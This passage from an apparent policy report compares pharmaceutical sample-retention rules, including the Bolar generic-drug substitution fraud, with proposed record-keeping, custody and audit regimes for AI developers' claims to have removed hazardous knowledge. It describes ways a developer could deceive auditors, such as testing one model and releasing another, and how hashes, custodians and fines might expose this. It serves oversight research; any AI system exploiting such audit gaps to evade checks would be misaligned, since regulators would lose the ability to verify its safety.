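| Regulation 536/2014, Article 58 (EU) | The master file of a clinical trial | Sponsor and investigator | 25 years after the trial ends | Mostly description |
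| Budapest Treaty | Microorganisms described in patents | Independent depositary | 30 years after deposit | Artefact |

### Samples of each batch

Section 211.170 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires manufacturers to keep at least twice the amount of an active ingredient or finished drug needed to test it against its specifications, not counting tests for sterility and fever-causing contaminants. If those tests use 40 tablets, the manufacturer must keep 80, in the container they are sold in or a similar one. Once a year, it must also look at samples from a selection of batches for signs of deterioration.

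The eCFR's *General requirements* requires drug makers to keep batch records about as long as the samples, so an inspector can compare the two while patients are still likely to be taking the drug. An open-weight model has no expiration date, and people may still be using it ten years after release, so the retention period for its records would need a different end point.

### The generic-drug scandal

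To sell a generic drug in the United States, a company has to show that the drug is bioequivalent to the brand-name original, meaning that the body absorbs about the same amount of the active ingredient at about the same rate. Volunteers usually take both products, and a laboratory compares the levels of the ingredient in their blood. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on these results when it approves the drug.

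In 1989 Vitarine Pharmaceuticals admitted that it had won approval for a generic version of Dyazide, a blood pressure drug, by putting the brand-name drug in its own capsules. The FDA had relied on a study in which the original "was compared to itself", as Representative John Dingell put it in the Los Angeles Times article *Firm Admits Giving FDA Wrong Drug*. The laboratory's records could have been in perfect order, because it had tested two products and they did match, so someone had to examine the capsules to discover the fraud.

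That happened at another company, Bolar Pharmaceutical, which had also substituted brand-name Dyazide for its own version. The drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet reported the case in *PharmaKinetics Former Chief Scientist Perkal Pleads Guilty*. PharmaKinetics, a contract laboratory in Baltimore, tested Bolar's drug in late 1986, and the FDA approved it the following August. On June 23, 1989, after hearing about Vitarine, the laboratory's chief scientist, Mark Perkal, examined the capsules the laboratory had kept. Their color was closer to the brand-name drug's than to Bolar's.

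Four days later, two Bolar executives came to Baltimore, admitted the substitution and asked Perkal to let them replace the capsules before the FDA collected them. He repeatedly refused. They threatened to withdraw their business and leave past bills unpaid, and said that if Bolar went down, the laboratory would too. The three men then flew to New York to consult Perkal's rabbi, and Perkal gave in. One of the executives swapped the capsules on June 28. FDA investigators collected the replacements on June 30.

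PharmaKinetics had already written to Bolar in 1982 to question the identity of another product. Bolar sent tablets that looked "legitimate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*. The laboratory went ahead with the test, and the FDA eventually approved the drug. In July 1989, an FDA investigator asked a third company, Par, to show a sample from an old study, and an executive deceived the investigator by substituting one from current production (Citeline's *Pars Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24*).

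Bolar also kept a second set of records to show FDA inspectors, according to the Department of Justice's *Circa Pharmaceuticals Pays U.S. $2.7 Million to Resolve Liability* (1996). Its later management acknowledged that the company had destroyed documents about how it made its version of Dyazide and fabricated others about the raw material (Pink Sheet's *Bolar's Former R&D Director Finelli Charged with Obstructing FDA Inspection*). A senior officer persuaded a manager to rewrite his log to omit one lot of the drug (Pink Sheet's *Former PharmaKinetics Exec Perkal Sentenced to Four Months Home Detention*).

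Bolar recalled the drug in February 1990, after it had brought in $140 million in two and a half years, according to the Pink Sheet. In 1991 Bolar pleaded guilty, paid $10 million in fines and agreed to take nearly all its approved generics off the market. It also settled with SmithKline, the maker of the original, for $40 million (Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Will Cost Bolar $40 Million*). A Vitarine vice president received 27 months in prison for substituting six brand-name drugs (Pink Sheet's *Bolar, Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted*). By July 1992, eight companies and 29 people, including five FDA employees, had pleaded guilty to fraud or corruption or lost at trial, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Approval Process*.

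The FDA found signs of fraud or serious manufacturing flaws at seven or more of the 20 largest generic drug companies, but its tests of leading generics found no "poison pills" (Los Angeles Times' *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No ‘Poison Pills’*). Similarly, a language model could show little hazardous knowledge in tests even if its developer had lied about filtering the training data.

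A company can sometimes keep a drug's approval despite bad records. In a later case, the FDA concluded that more than four years of studies by Cetero, a laboratory in Houston, might be worthless. About 100 drugs had won approval based at least partly on Cetero's tests. The FDA left them on the market while it reviewed them, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*.

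### Custody by the testing laboratory

The FDA was drafting a rule on retaining drug samples in 1989, issued an interim version in November 1990, and explained the final version in *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993). Whoever runs a bioequivalence study must keep samples of both the generic and the comparison drug for five years. If the FDA doesn't approve the generic, the five years start when the study ends.

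Several companies asked to store the samples themselves, arguing that laboratories and hospitals lacked suitable space. The FDA refused, because a company with custody could replace or alter the samples. A company that hires a laboratory can't choose which tablets go into storage. It must send enough for both the study and the reserve, and the laboratory picks at random which to keep. The laboratory may pay an independent warehouse to store the reserve samples. If the laboratory closes, it must transfer them to an independent third party instead of returning them to the company.

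Companies also objected that many drugs would deteriorate within five years. The FDA replied that a chemist could still tell an expired generic from the original by its fillers, binders or tracer ingredients. An old sample could therefore help identify a drug's maker even if it could no longer be used to measure the drug's original strength.

The rule requires keeping enough of each drug for five full sets of release tests, the checks a manufacturer makes before selling a batch. The FDA used these tests only to set the quantity, not because it planned to run them, and said the amount was enough to repeat the whole study if necessary. According to the FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024), the agency now generally accepts 30 single doses or three multi-dose packages because newer methods are more sensitive and destroy less of the sample.

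The FDA put the total cost at about $100,000 for an estimated 360 applications a year, or less than $300 each. Storage accounted for $2,800, and nearly all the rest was the price of the brand-name drugs.

Laboratories still break the rule. The FDA reports that its inspectors frequently find no samples at testing sites, in many cases because the laboratory has sent them back to the company. Some doctors who run studies in their own clinics don't realize that the rule applies to them. If a site has kept no samples, the FDA may disregard its data without proving fraud, and the company may have to repeat the study. The FDA can also refuse or withdraw approval if a company or laboratory won't hand over samples it has requested.

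Bolar's capsules were already at the laboratory, so storing the samples there would not have been enough to prevent the swap. PharmaKinetics was a separate company, but it depended on Bolar for business. The 1993 rule reduces this risk because FDA staff normally collect samples during an inspection before approval, which leaves less time for a swap. A laboratory that tests AI models could also deposit a checkpoint's hash with an outside body on the day it received the file, which would expose a later swap.

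### Laboratory archives and trial files

Before testing a drug on people, companies carry out nonclinical studies, such as toxicity tests on animals. According to the text on FindLaw, 21 CFR 58.195 requires laboratories to keep records of these studies for the shortest of several periods, including two years after the FDA approves the drug and five years after the company submits the results. If a company submits its results in January 2026 with an application to sell a drug, and the FDA approves the drug in January 2028, the first period ends in January 2030 and the second in January 2031, so the laboratory can discard the records in January 2030.

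The rule makes an exception for fragile specimens and drug samples that change in storage. The laboratory must keep them only while their quality "affords evaluation". If the laboratory closes, its archive goes to the company that commissioned the study. The FDA rejected this arrangement for bioequivalence samples.

The EU requires the master file of a clinical trial to be kept for 25 years. This file contains the documents inspectors need to check how researchers ran the trial and how reliable its data are. It must remain complete and legible, and any alteration must be traceable. The AI Act's retention period for documentation is ten years. Harm from a drug can take decades to appear, and copies of an open-weight model could circulate for as long.

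Drug law sets its longest retention periods for documents, partly because many drug samples wouldn't last 25 years. That reason doesn't apply to an AI developer's files, so it doesn't justify a shorter retention period for them than for the developer's documents.

### Electronic records

Since 1997, 21 CFR Part 11 has required an audit trail for electronic records kept under FDA rules, much like the one US brokers can use instead of write-once storage. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. If Bolar's manager had kept his log in such a system, investigators could have read the lines he removed.

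Regulators expect data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, which they abbreviate as ALCOA. Part 11 Solutions' *Data Integrity and Compliance FDA Guidance* lists questions an inspector might ask, such as whether staff documented their work as they did it and whether only authorized people could change the records.

These principles would suit the log of a filtering run. The log would name the engineer who started the run, and the software would write each entry as the work happened. The developer would keep the original log rather than a summary, in a format people could still open, and its document counts would match the data. Even an accurate account would not be contemporaneous if it were written for a regulator three years later.

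### The EU's draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing

The EU has drafted rules, called Annex 22, for drug companies that use AI in manufacturing, for example to spot defective vials. The consultation closed in October 2025, and the EU had not adopted a final version by August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). For critical uses, the draft allows only models that don't change in operation and always give the same output for the same input, which excludes large language models. The European Medicines Agency is reconsidering this exclusion and scheduled a workshop on the annex for June 30 and July 1, 2026 (GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*).

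The draft requires a company to keep the actual test data along with its report on the test. If the data came from physical objects, such as vials, the company must keep those too where relevant. It must also keep test data separate from training data and record who has had access to it. This goes further than the EU's AI Act, which requires only descriptions of the training and test datasets for high-risk systems.

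The draft has weaker requirements for the models themselves. A company must control and document changes to a model and be able to detect unauthorized ones, but the draft doesn't expressly require it to keep a working copy of each retired version. An inspector in 2031 might therefore have the original test images but not the model that classified them in 2027. The draft also doesn't require the company to keep the training data.

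### Deposits of microorganisms

Patent law has used outside custodians for decades. A patent applicant must explain the invention well enough for other experts to reproduce it. A written description is often not enough for a newly discovered bacterium, so the applicant deposits a living sample. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, a single deposit with a recognized collection, such as ATCC in the United States or DSMZ in Germany, is valid for patent applications in all member countries.

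The collection checks that the organism is alive, issues a dated receipt and stores it for at least 30 years. If someone requests a sample late in that period, the collection must keep the organism for at least five years after the request. It can release samples only to people entitled to them under the treaty's rules. If the organism dies, the inventor can replace it and keep the original date, but must sign a statement that the new one is the same.

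A microorganism is more like a checkpoint than a tablet is, because anyone who obtains a microorganism or a checkpoint can make more of it. Collections of microorganisms publish lists of what they accept, and many exclude the most dangerous pathogens. A custodian of AI models might similarly refuse a checkpoint that contains weapons knowledge if it couldn't keep the checkpoint secure.

Inventors accept the cost and the loss of secrecy because they get a patent in return. Developers get no comparable benefit from depositing checkpoints, so few are likely to do it unless a law or a major customer requires it.

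### Reserve samples and checkpoints

A checkpoint saved before unlearning serves much the same purpose as a reserve sample of a drug, because it lets someone independent repeat the developer's test, perhaps with a better method. Bioequivalence studies are an especially close parallel because they compare two drug products, and checking a claim that unlearning worked means comparing two versions of a model.

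A generic drug company wants the two products to look the same, and Bolar achieved this by submitting the original. An AI developer, however, wants its two models to differ, so it might give the laboratory a heavily unlearned model and release a milder version that works better. For an open-weight model, the laboratory could expose this by comparing the hash of the file it tested with the hash of the public file, but users of a model that runs only on the developer's servers have no file to compare.

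In some ways a checkpoint is better evidence than a drug sample. Testing uses up tablets, but an auditor can test a checkpoint any number of times. A checkpoint also doesn't deteriorate as long as someone maintains the storage and the software, so an AI law wouldn't need an exception for decay.

The analogy is weaker for a training corpus. A few tablets can represent a batch because the manufacturer mixes the ingredients to make every tablet alike, but a small sample of a corpus can easily miss the rare hazardous documents.

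Copying also makes theft harder to notice. If someone steals a bottle of tablets, the storeroom's count comes up short, but a thief who copies a checkpoint leaves the original in place. A custodian can confirm that it still has the file without knowing whether anyone else has a copy.

The most important difference is that a manufacturer's reserve samples contain the same drug that pharmacies already sell, while the pre-removal checkpoint is the version that the developer decided was too dangerous to release. A clinic can store 30 tablets in a locked cabinet, but few testing laboratories could protect such a model from a determined attacker.

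The FDA had to remove the samples from the drug company's custody to prevent substitution. For a checkpoint, the laboratory could hold just the hash, while the developer stored the file under a legal duty to keep it.

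## What retention duties have been proposed for AI, and how do the designs compare?

Proposals for AI record-keeping range from requiring a few paragraphs of description to requiring everything needed to retrain the model. Most proposals that cover the artefacts themselves assume an inspection within weeks or months, while ten-year retention periods mostly apply to descriptions. If someone challenges a removal claim after five years, an investigator needs the developer to have kept the artefacts for that long.

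### What to keep

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, collected public comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. Its *AI System Documentation* (2024) quotes a comment from Audit AI, which proposed that the minimum a developer keeps for each model "should be the amount necessary to retrain the model", including the dataset, the architecture, the training schedule and the random seed.

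A developer that followed this rule would keep far more than the US frontier laws require. But retraining a filtered model takes only the data that passed the filter, so the developer could still delete the reject set and the filter version. The rule works better for unlearning, because anyone who repeated the whole recipe would recreate the pre-removal checkpoint, though at roughly the cost of the original training. In its conclusion, NTIA supported keeping "documentation" but did not adopt Audit AI's list.

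Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes a scheme for checking large training runs:

1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip stores its hash.
2. The developer also stores a training transcript, which contains the data in the order of use, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
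3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes and asks for the transcript behind each one.
4. On an isolated cluster that both sides trust, they rerun parts of the training and check whether the data complied with the rules.

Shavit estimates that for a company with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations. This assumes each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. One rule he has in mind would require checking whether a language model's training text contains code for cyberattacks, which is close to verifying a removal claim.

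The hash on the chip would help connect a corpus to a particular training run, which an ordinary hash commitment can't do. But the scheme needs chips with new security features and a test that reliably detects a false transcript. Shavit left the test as an open problem.

Proposals for auditing focus on what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the first level, which it recommends as a baseline for all frontier AI, auditors test several versions of a model and mostly rely on the company's statements about training. The second, its near-term goal for the most advanced developers, adds samples of training logs and subsets of the training data. At the third, auditors get all the training data and cryptographic evidence of how the company trained the model. The fourth adds tamper-evident logs across the company's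 computers.

The second level would be too weak to verify many claims that hazardous data was removed, because a subset of the data can easily omit the rare hazardous documents that a filter missed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

Researchers who study arms-control-style agreements want similar evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that countries check whether models were produced as their developers claim, and whether declared models, data and code have the required properties. These properties could include the absence of biological-weapons material.

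Other proposals are designed to help investigate accidents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep activity logs and system documentation for investigators. They list training data containing information about weapons as a possible cause of incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that the logs also record fine-tuning and changes to safety layers, so that an investigator could tell when a developer had changed its model.

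*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) covers more of the artefacts. It lists hashing and signing the weights and datasets, saving checkpoints, and recording how one model was derived from another. But this forensic work begins after an incident, so it can't recover a corpus that the developer deleted years earlier.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers can adapt for their own safety policies, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its record-keeping section requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, but doesn't mention the training data, the filter or earlier checkpoints. A developer could easily add a list of artefacts to keep. METR based the template mainly on the EU code of practice and California's law, and notes that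 it doesn't necessarily reflect its own view of an ideal framework.

An archive built for auditing can still omit files needed to repeat the audits. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning that a customer outsources to another company. Its evidence package contains settings, hashes, logs and verdicts, but omits some of the large numerical files. Readers can recompute the reported results, but they would need the missing files and compatible hardware to repeat all the audits.

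### For how long

The law firm DLA Piper suggested to NTIA that developers keep records for three years after a system is no longer in active use or development. A group of music organizations wanted records kept for at least seven years after the system is discontinued. In METR's template, the period is ten years from the model's release.

A developer that releases a model in September 2026 and withdraws it a year later could discard its records in 2030 under DLA Piper's rule, 2034 under the music organizations' rule and 2036 under METR's. But if the model stayed in use until 2038, METR's retention period would end two years before the developer withdrew it.

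People can keep using their copies of an open-weight model after the developer stops supporting it, so a retention period that starts when use ends might never start. A workable rule would require retention for ten years from release or three years from withdrawal, whichever ends later. For open-weight models, it would treat the end of the developer's support as withdrawal.

Shavit's scheme requires the developer to keep each transcript until the inspectors have checked it, rather than for a fixed period. This limits the storage cost but leaves no transcript to consult if there is a challenge several years later.

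### Who holds the records

Most proposals leave the records with the developer. This is cheap and avoids making more copies, but a developer can lose its files, replace them or go bankrupt.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments hold a description of each frontier model. Developers would register a model before release, state the amount, type and origin of its training data, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The government's copy would survive the developer's bankruptcy, and if the registry kept old entries, the developer couldn't change its account unnoticed. But the registry is deliberately minimal and mostly collects information that developers already have, so it wouldn't hold the training data, filter versions or checkpoints themselves.

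An independent custodian could hold the artefacts instead, as testing laboratories do with reserve samples of drugs. Software customers use a similar arrangement called escrow, in which an agent holds a supplier's source code and releases it if the supplier goes out of business. For a removal claim, the agent would receive the filter version, training corpus, reject set and logs soon after the model's release. It would check the hashes, seal the artefacts and open them only under conditions set in advance.

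Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, argue that the two sides rarely agree on a third party and that such audits are often too expensive to be practical. Their alternative, the zero-knowledge system ZkAudit, lets auditors query hidden data, but the developer would still have to keep the data. A law could settle the disagreement by letting a regulator approve several custodians and the developer choose one. It would also have to permit the transfer of data to the custodian, which privacy and copyright law might otherwise prevent.

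The pre-removal checkpoint would usually be too dangerous to deposit, so the custodian could hold only its hash.

### Who may look, and when

Dehghantanha and Homayoun show why access matters with an invented case in which an AI financial adviser starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The developer can test whether poisoned training data was the cause. The firm that uses the model has logs and prompts but can't inspect the model. An outside regulator sees only the harmful answers and reaches a much less certain conclusion. A regulator investigating a removal claim would be in the same position unless the law gave it access to the artefacts.

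More access also creates more opportunities for leaks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses limiting what each auditor can see, setting time limits on access and having auditors work in a "clean room", an isolated environment for examining confidential material. Brundage and colleagues also suggest on-site work and company-monitored devices. These measures suit a reject set because an expert can judge a sample of documents without taking copies away.

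*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends interviews and whistleblower programs, which can cover many kinds of claims. An engineer might remember that a filter failed on some machines. That could help an investigator decide where to look, but a five-year-old memory of a threshold or file name would be weak evidence on its own.

### What happens if a record is missing

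The proposals differ in how they treat missing evidence. Shavit compares his inspections to financial audits, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and disputes to go to arbitration. McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to register a model, and require other companies to use only registered models.

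It is reasonable to presume the claim was false when a developer refuses to hand over a file it has. The same presumption is harsher when a fire destroyed the file or an employee deleted it by mistake. In such cases, the claim could lapse instead. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audit findings, which would lapse or be downgraded when the assumptions behind them no longer held. If a developer lost its corpus in 2029, nobody would have to prove why, but the developer would have to withdraw its statement that it had removed weapons knowledge, and customers and regulators could no longer rely on that statement.

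This has little effect on a developer that has already sold the model and no longer needs the claim. A fixed fine for each missing artefact would give such a developer a reason to keep the files.

### Inspections and fines

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding et al., 2026) uses game theory to study how inspections and fines affect compliance with requests to delete personal data, not hazardous knowledge. In its model, a company decides how thoroughly to unlearn the data, and an auditor decides how many tests to run. More thorough unlearning makes the company's product worse, but weaker unlearning is easier for the auditor to detect.

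The company's choice is a number, ε, which is 0 for complete removal and rises as the unlearning gets weaker. In the simplified version of the model, the probability that m tests detect a violation is:

1 − e^(−mε)

If ε is 0.5, one test detects the violation 39% of the time, three tests 78% and six tests 95%, so the second three tests add much less than the first three. In the simulations, the effect of higher fines also leveled off once the fine was about twice the cost of a single test.

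Weaker unlearning can also justify fewer tests, because it makes a violation much easier to detect. If the fine is 20 times the cost of a test, the auditor's best choice is about seven tests when ε is 0.14 but only three when ε is 1. Lin and colleagues conclude that when the fine and the number of deletion requests are both already high, an auditor may do best to inspect less as requests increase further.

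They also find that announcing the number of tests in advance raises the auditor's own score, which combines compliance with income from fines minus the cost of testing. An auditor that puts enough weight on money would announce fewer tests and accept weaker unlearning.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the tests are independent and as powerful as theory allows, that one failed test counts as a violation, and that the auditor knows how unlearning affects the AI model and what share of the data the company has to delete. Lin and colleagues calibrated their own model on a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters. The general pattern of diminishing returns may well apply to removal claims, but the numbers probably don't.

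The model also assumes that a useful test always exists. If a developer has deleted the evidence and no test can tell a true claim from a false one, neither more inspections nor larger fines will deter false claims. A fine for the missing file avoids this problem, as the SEC's fines for unsaved messages did. For example, if a false removal claim carries a $10 million fine but investigators can prove only 5% of false claims, the expected fine is $500,000. If every inspection would reveal a missing corpus, a $1 million fine for not having it is twice as strong a deterrent for a developer that expects an inspection.

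### A 2026 claim, challenged in 2031

Suppose a lab releases an open-weight model in September 2026 and states that it used a classifier to remove biological-weapons material from a collection of 10 billion documents. In 2031, university researchers find that after a little extra training on ordinary text, the model gives accurate advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. A regulator investigating this can test the public weights under any retention rule, but the other evidence available to it depends on the rule.

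| Question | Description only | Hashes plus description | Sealed artefacts with a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the lab run the filter it described? | No answer, unless the lab's own documents contradict each other | Only if the lab has also kept the files | Yes for the sealed corpus, by rerunning the filter |
| What did the filter miss? | No answer | Possibly a few documents that someone can supply in exactly the same form | A good estimate, from a targeted search |
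| How much did filtering reduce the model's knowledge? | No answer | No answer without the files | An estimate, from small models trained with and without the reject set |
| Did the model learn from this corpus? | No answer | No answer without the files | Only with checkpoints and training logs |

With only a description of the filter, the regulator could show that the lab had misled the public if, for example, the lab's internal account described a much weaker filter than its public statement did. If the two accounts agreed, the regulator could not tell whether the lab was being honest.

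Hashes would help most if the lab had kept the files voluntarily, because the regulator could confirm that nobody had changed them since 2026. If the lab had instead deleted the corpus and kept only a list of the documents' hashes, the list would take up 320 gigabytes at 32 bytes per hash and cost less than $40 to store for ten years. The researchers could hash a paper they suspected the model had learned from and look for that hash in the list. A match would prove that the paper was in the corpus the lab had committed to, which could help disprove the lab's claim. Failing to find a match would hardly confirm the claim, because a single different line break changes the hash.

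With the sealed artefacts, the regulator could rerun the filter to confirm that no document in the corpus scored above the stated threshold, then search the corpus with a better classifier from 2031. If the search found 4,000 hazardous documents and the reject set contained another 96,000, the filter would have caught about 96% of the known hazardous material. The lab would have run its filter honestly but not removed everything.

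If the 4,000 documents included instructions for growing the pathogen, those instructions would probably explain the model's advice. If not, the model might have learned them in a later training stage or worked them out from ordinary biology. The deposit should therefore include the data from later stages too, as well as enough checkpoints to test whether the lab trained the model on the deposited corpus.

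### Objections

Critics could argue that a retention duty would burden small and open developers. Audits would cost more than storage, which costs about $100,000 over ten years for a very large open-weight model. Brundage and colleagues estimate that audits cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level, $1 million or more at the second and several million dollars a year at the top two. A law could reduce the burden by requiring every covered developer to keep the artefacts but auditing only some developers, or only claims that someone has challenged with evidence. Open developers that already publish their corpus could meet much of the duty by depositing a copy in a public archive.

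The objection is stronger for pre-removal checkpoints, which a small developer may be unable to guard. A law could let such a developer delete the checkpoint after an outside audit.

A retention duty that applies only to developers who make removal claims would discourage those claims. One solution is to require every developer of a model above a certain size to state whether it filtered the training data or used unlearning, and to keep the evidence if it did. Some developers might then stop filtering to avoid the duty. Regulators and large customers could counter this by giving credit only for removal that a developer can prove. Brundage and colleagues propose using government purchasing and insurance to encourage audits, and the same incentives could reward evidence of removal. Developers would probably still make fewer claims, but little would be lost if nobody could have checked the missing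 ones.

Theft is the most serious objection to central custody. If 20 developers deposited their reject sets with one custodian, a single break-in could expose them all. Sealing the files also doesn't protect them from a careless or dishonest auditor who later opens them. In the current version of *ReplayAudit*, the auditor sees the checkpoints and data for every part of the training it reruns, and hiding them from the auditor remains a goal for later work.

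A law could limit this risk by spreading deposits among several custodians and leaving the most dangerous files with the developers. Shavit's isolated cluster would let an inspector run agreed tests without seeing the raw data, though experts judging a filter's mistakes would still have to read some of the documents. These safeguards would make inspections slower and more expensive, which is acceptable if regulators open the files only for serious challenges.
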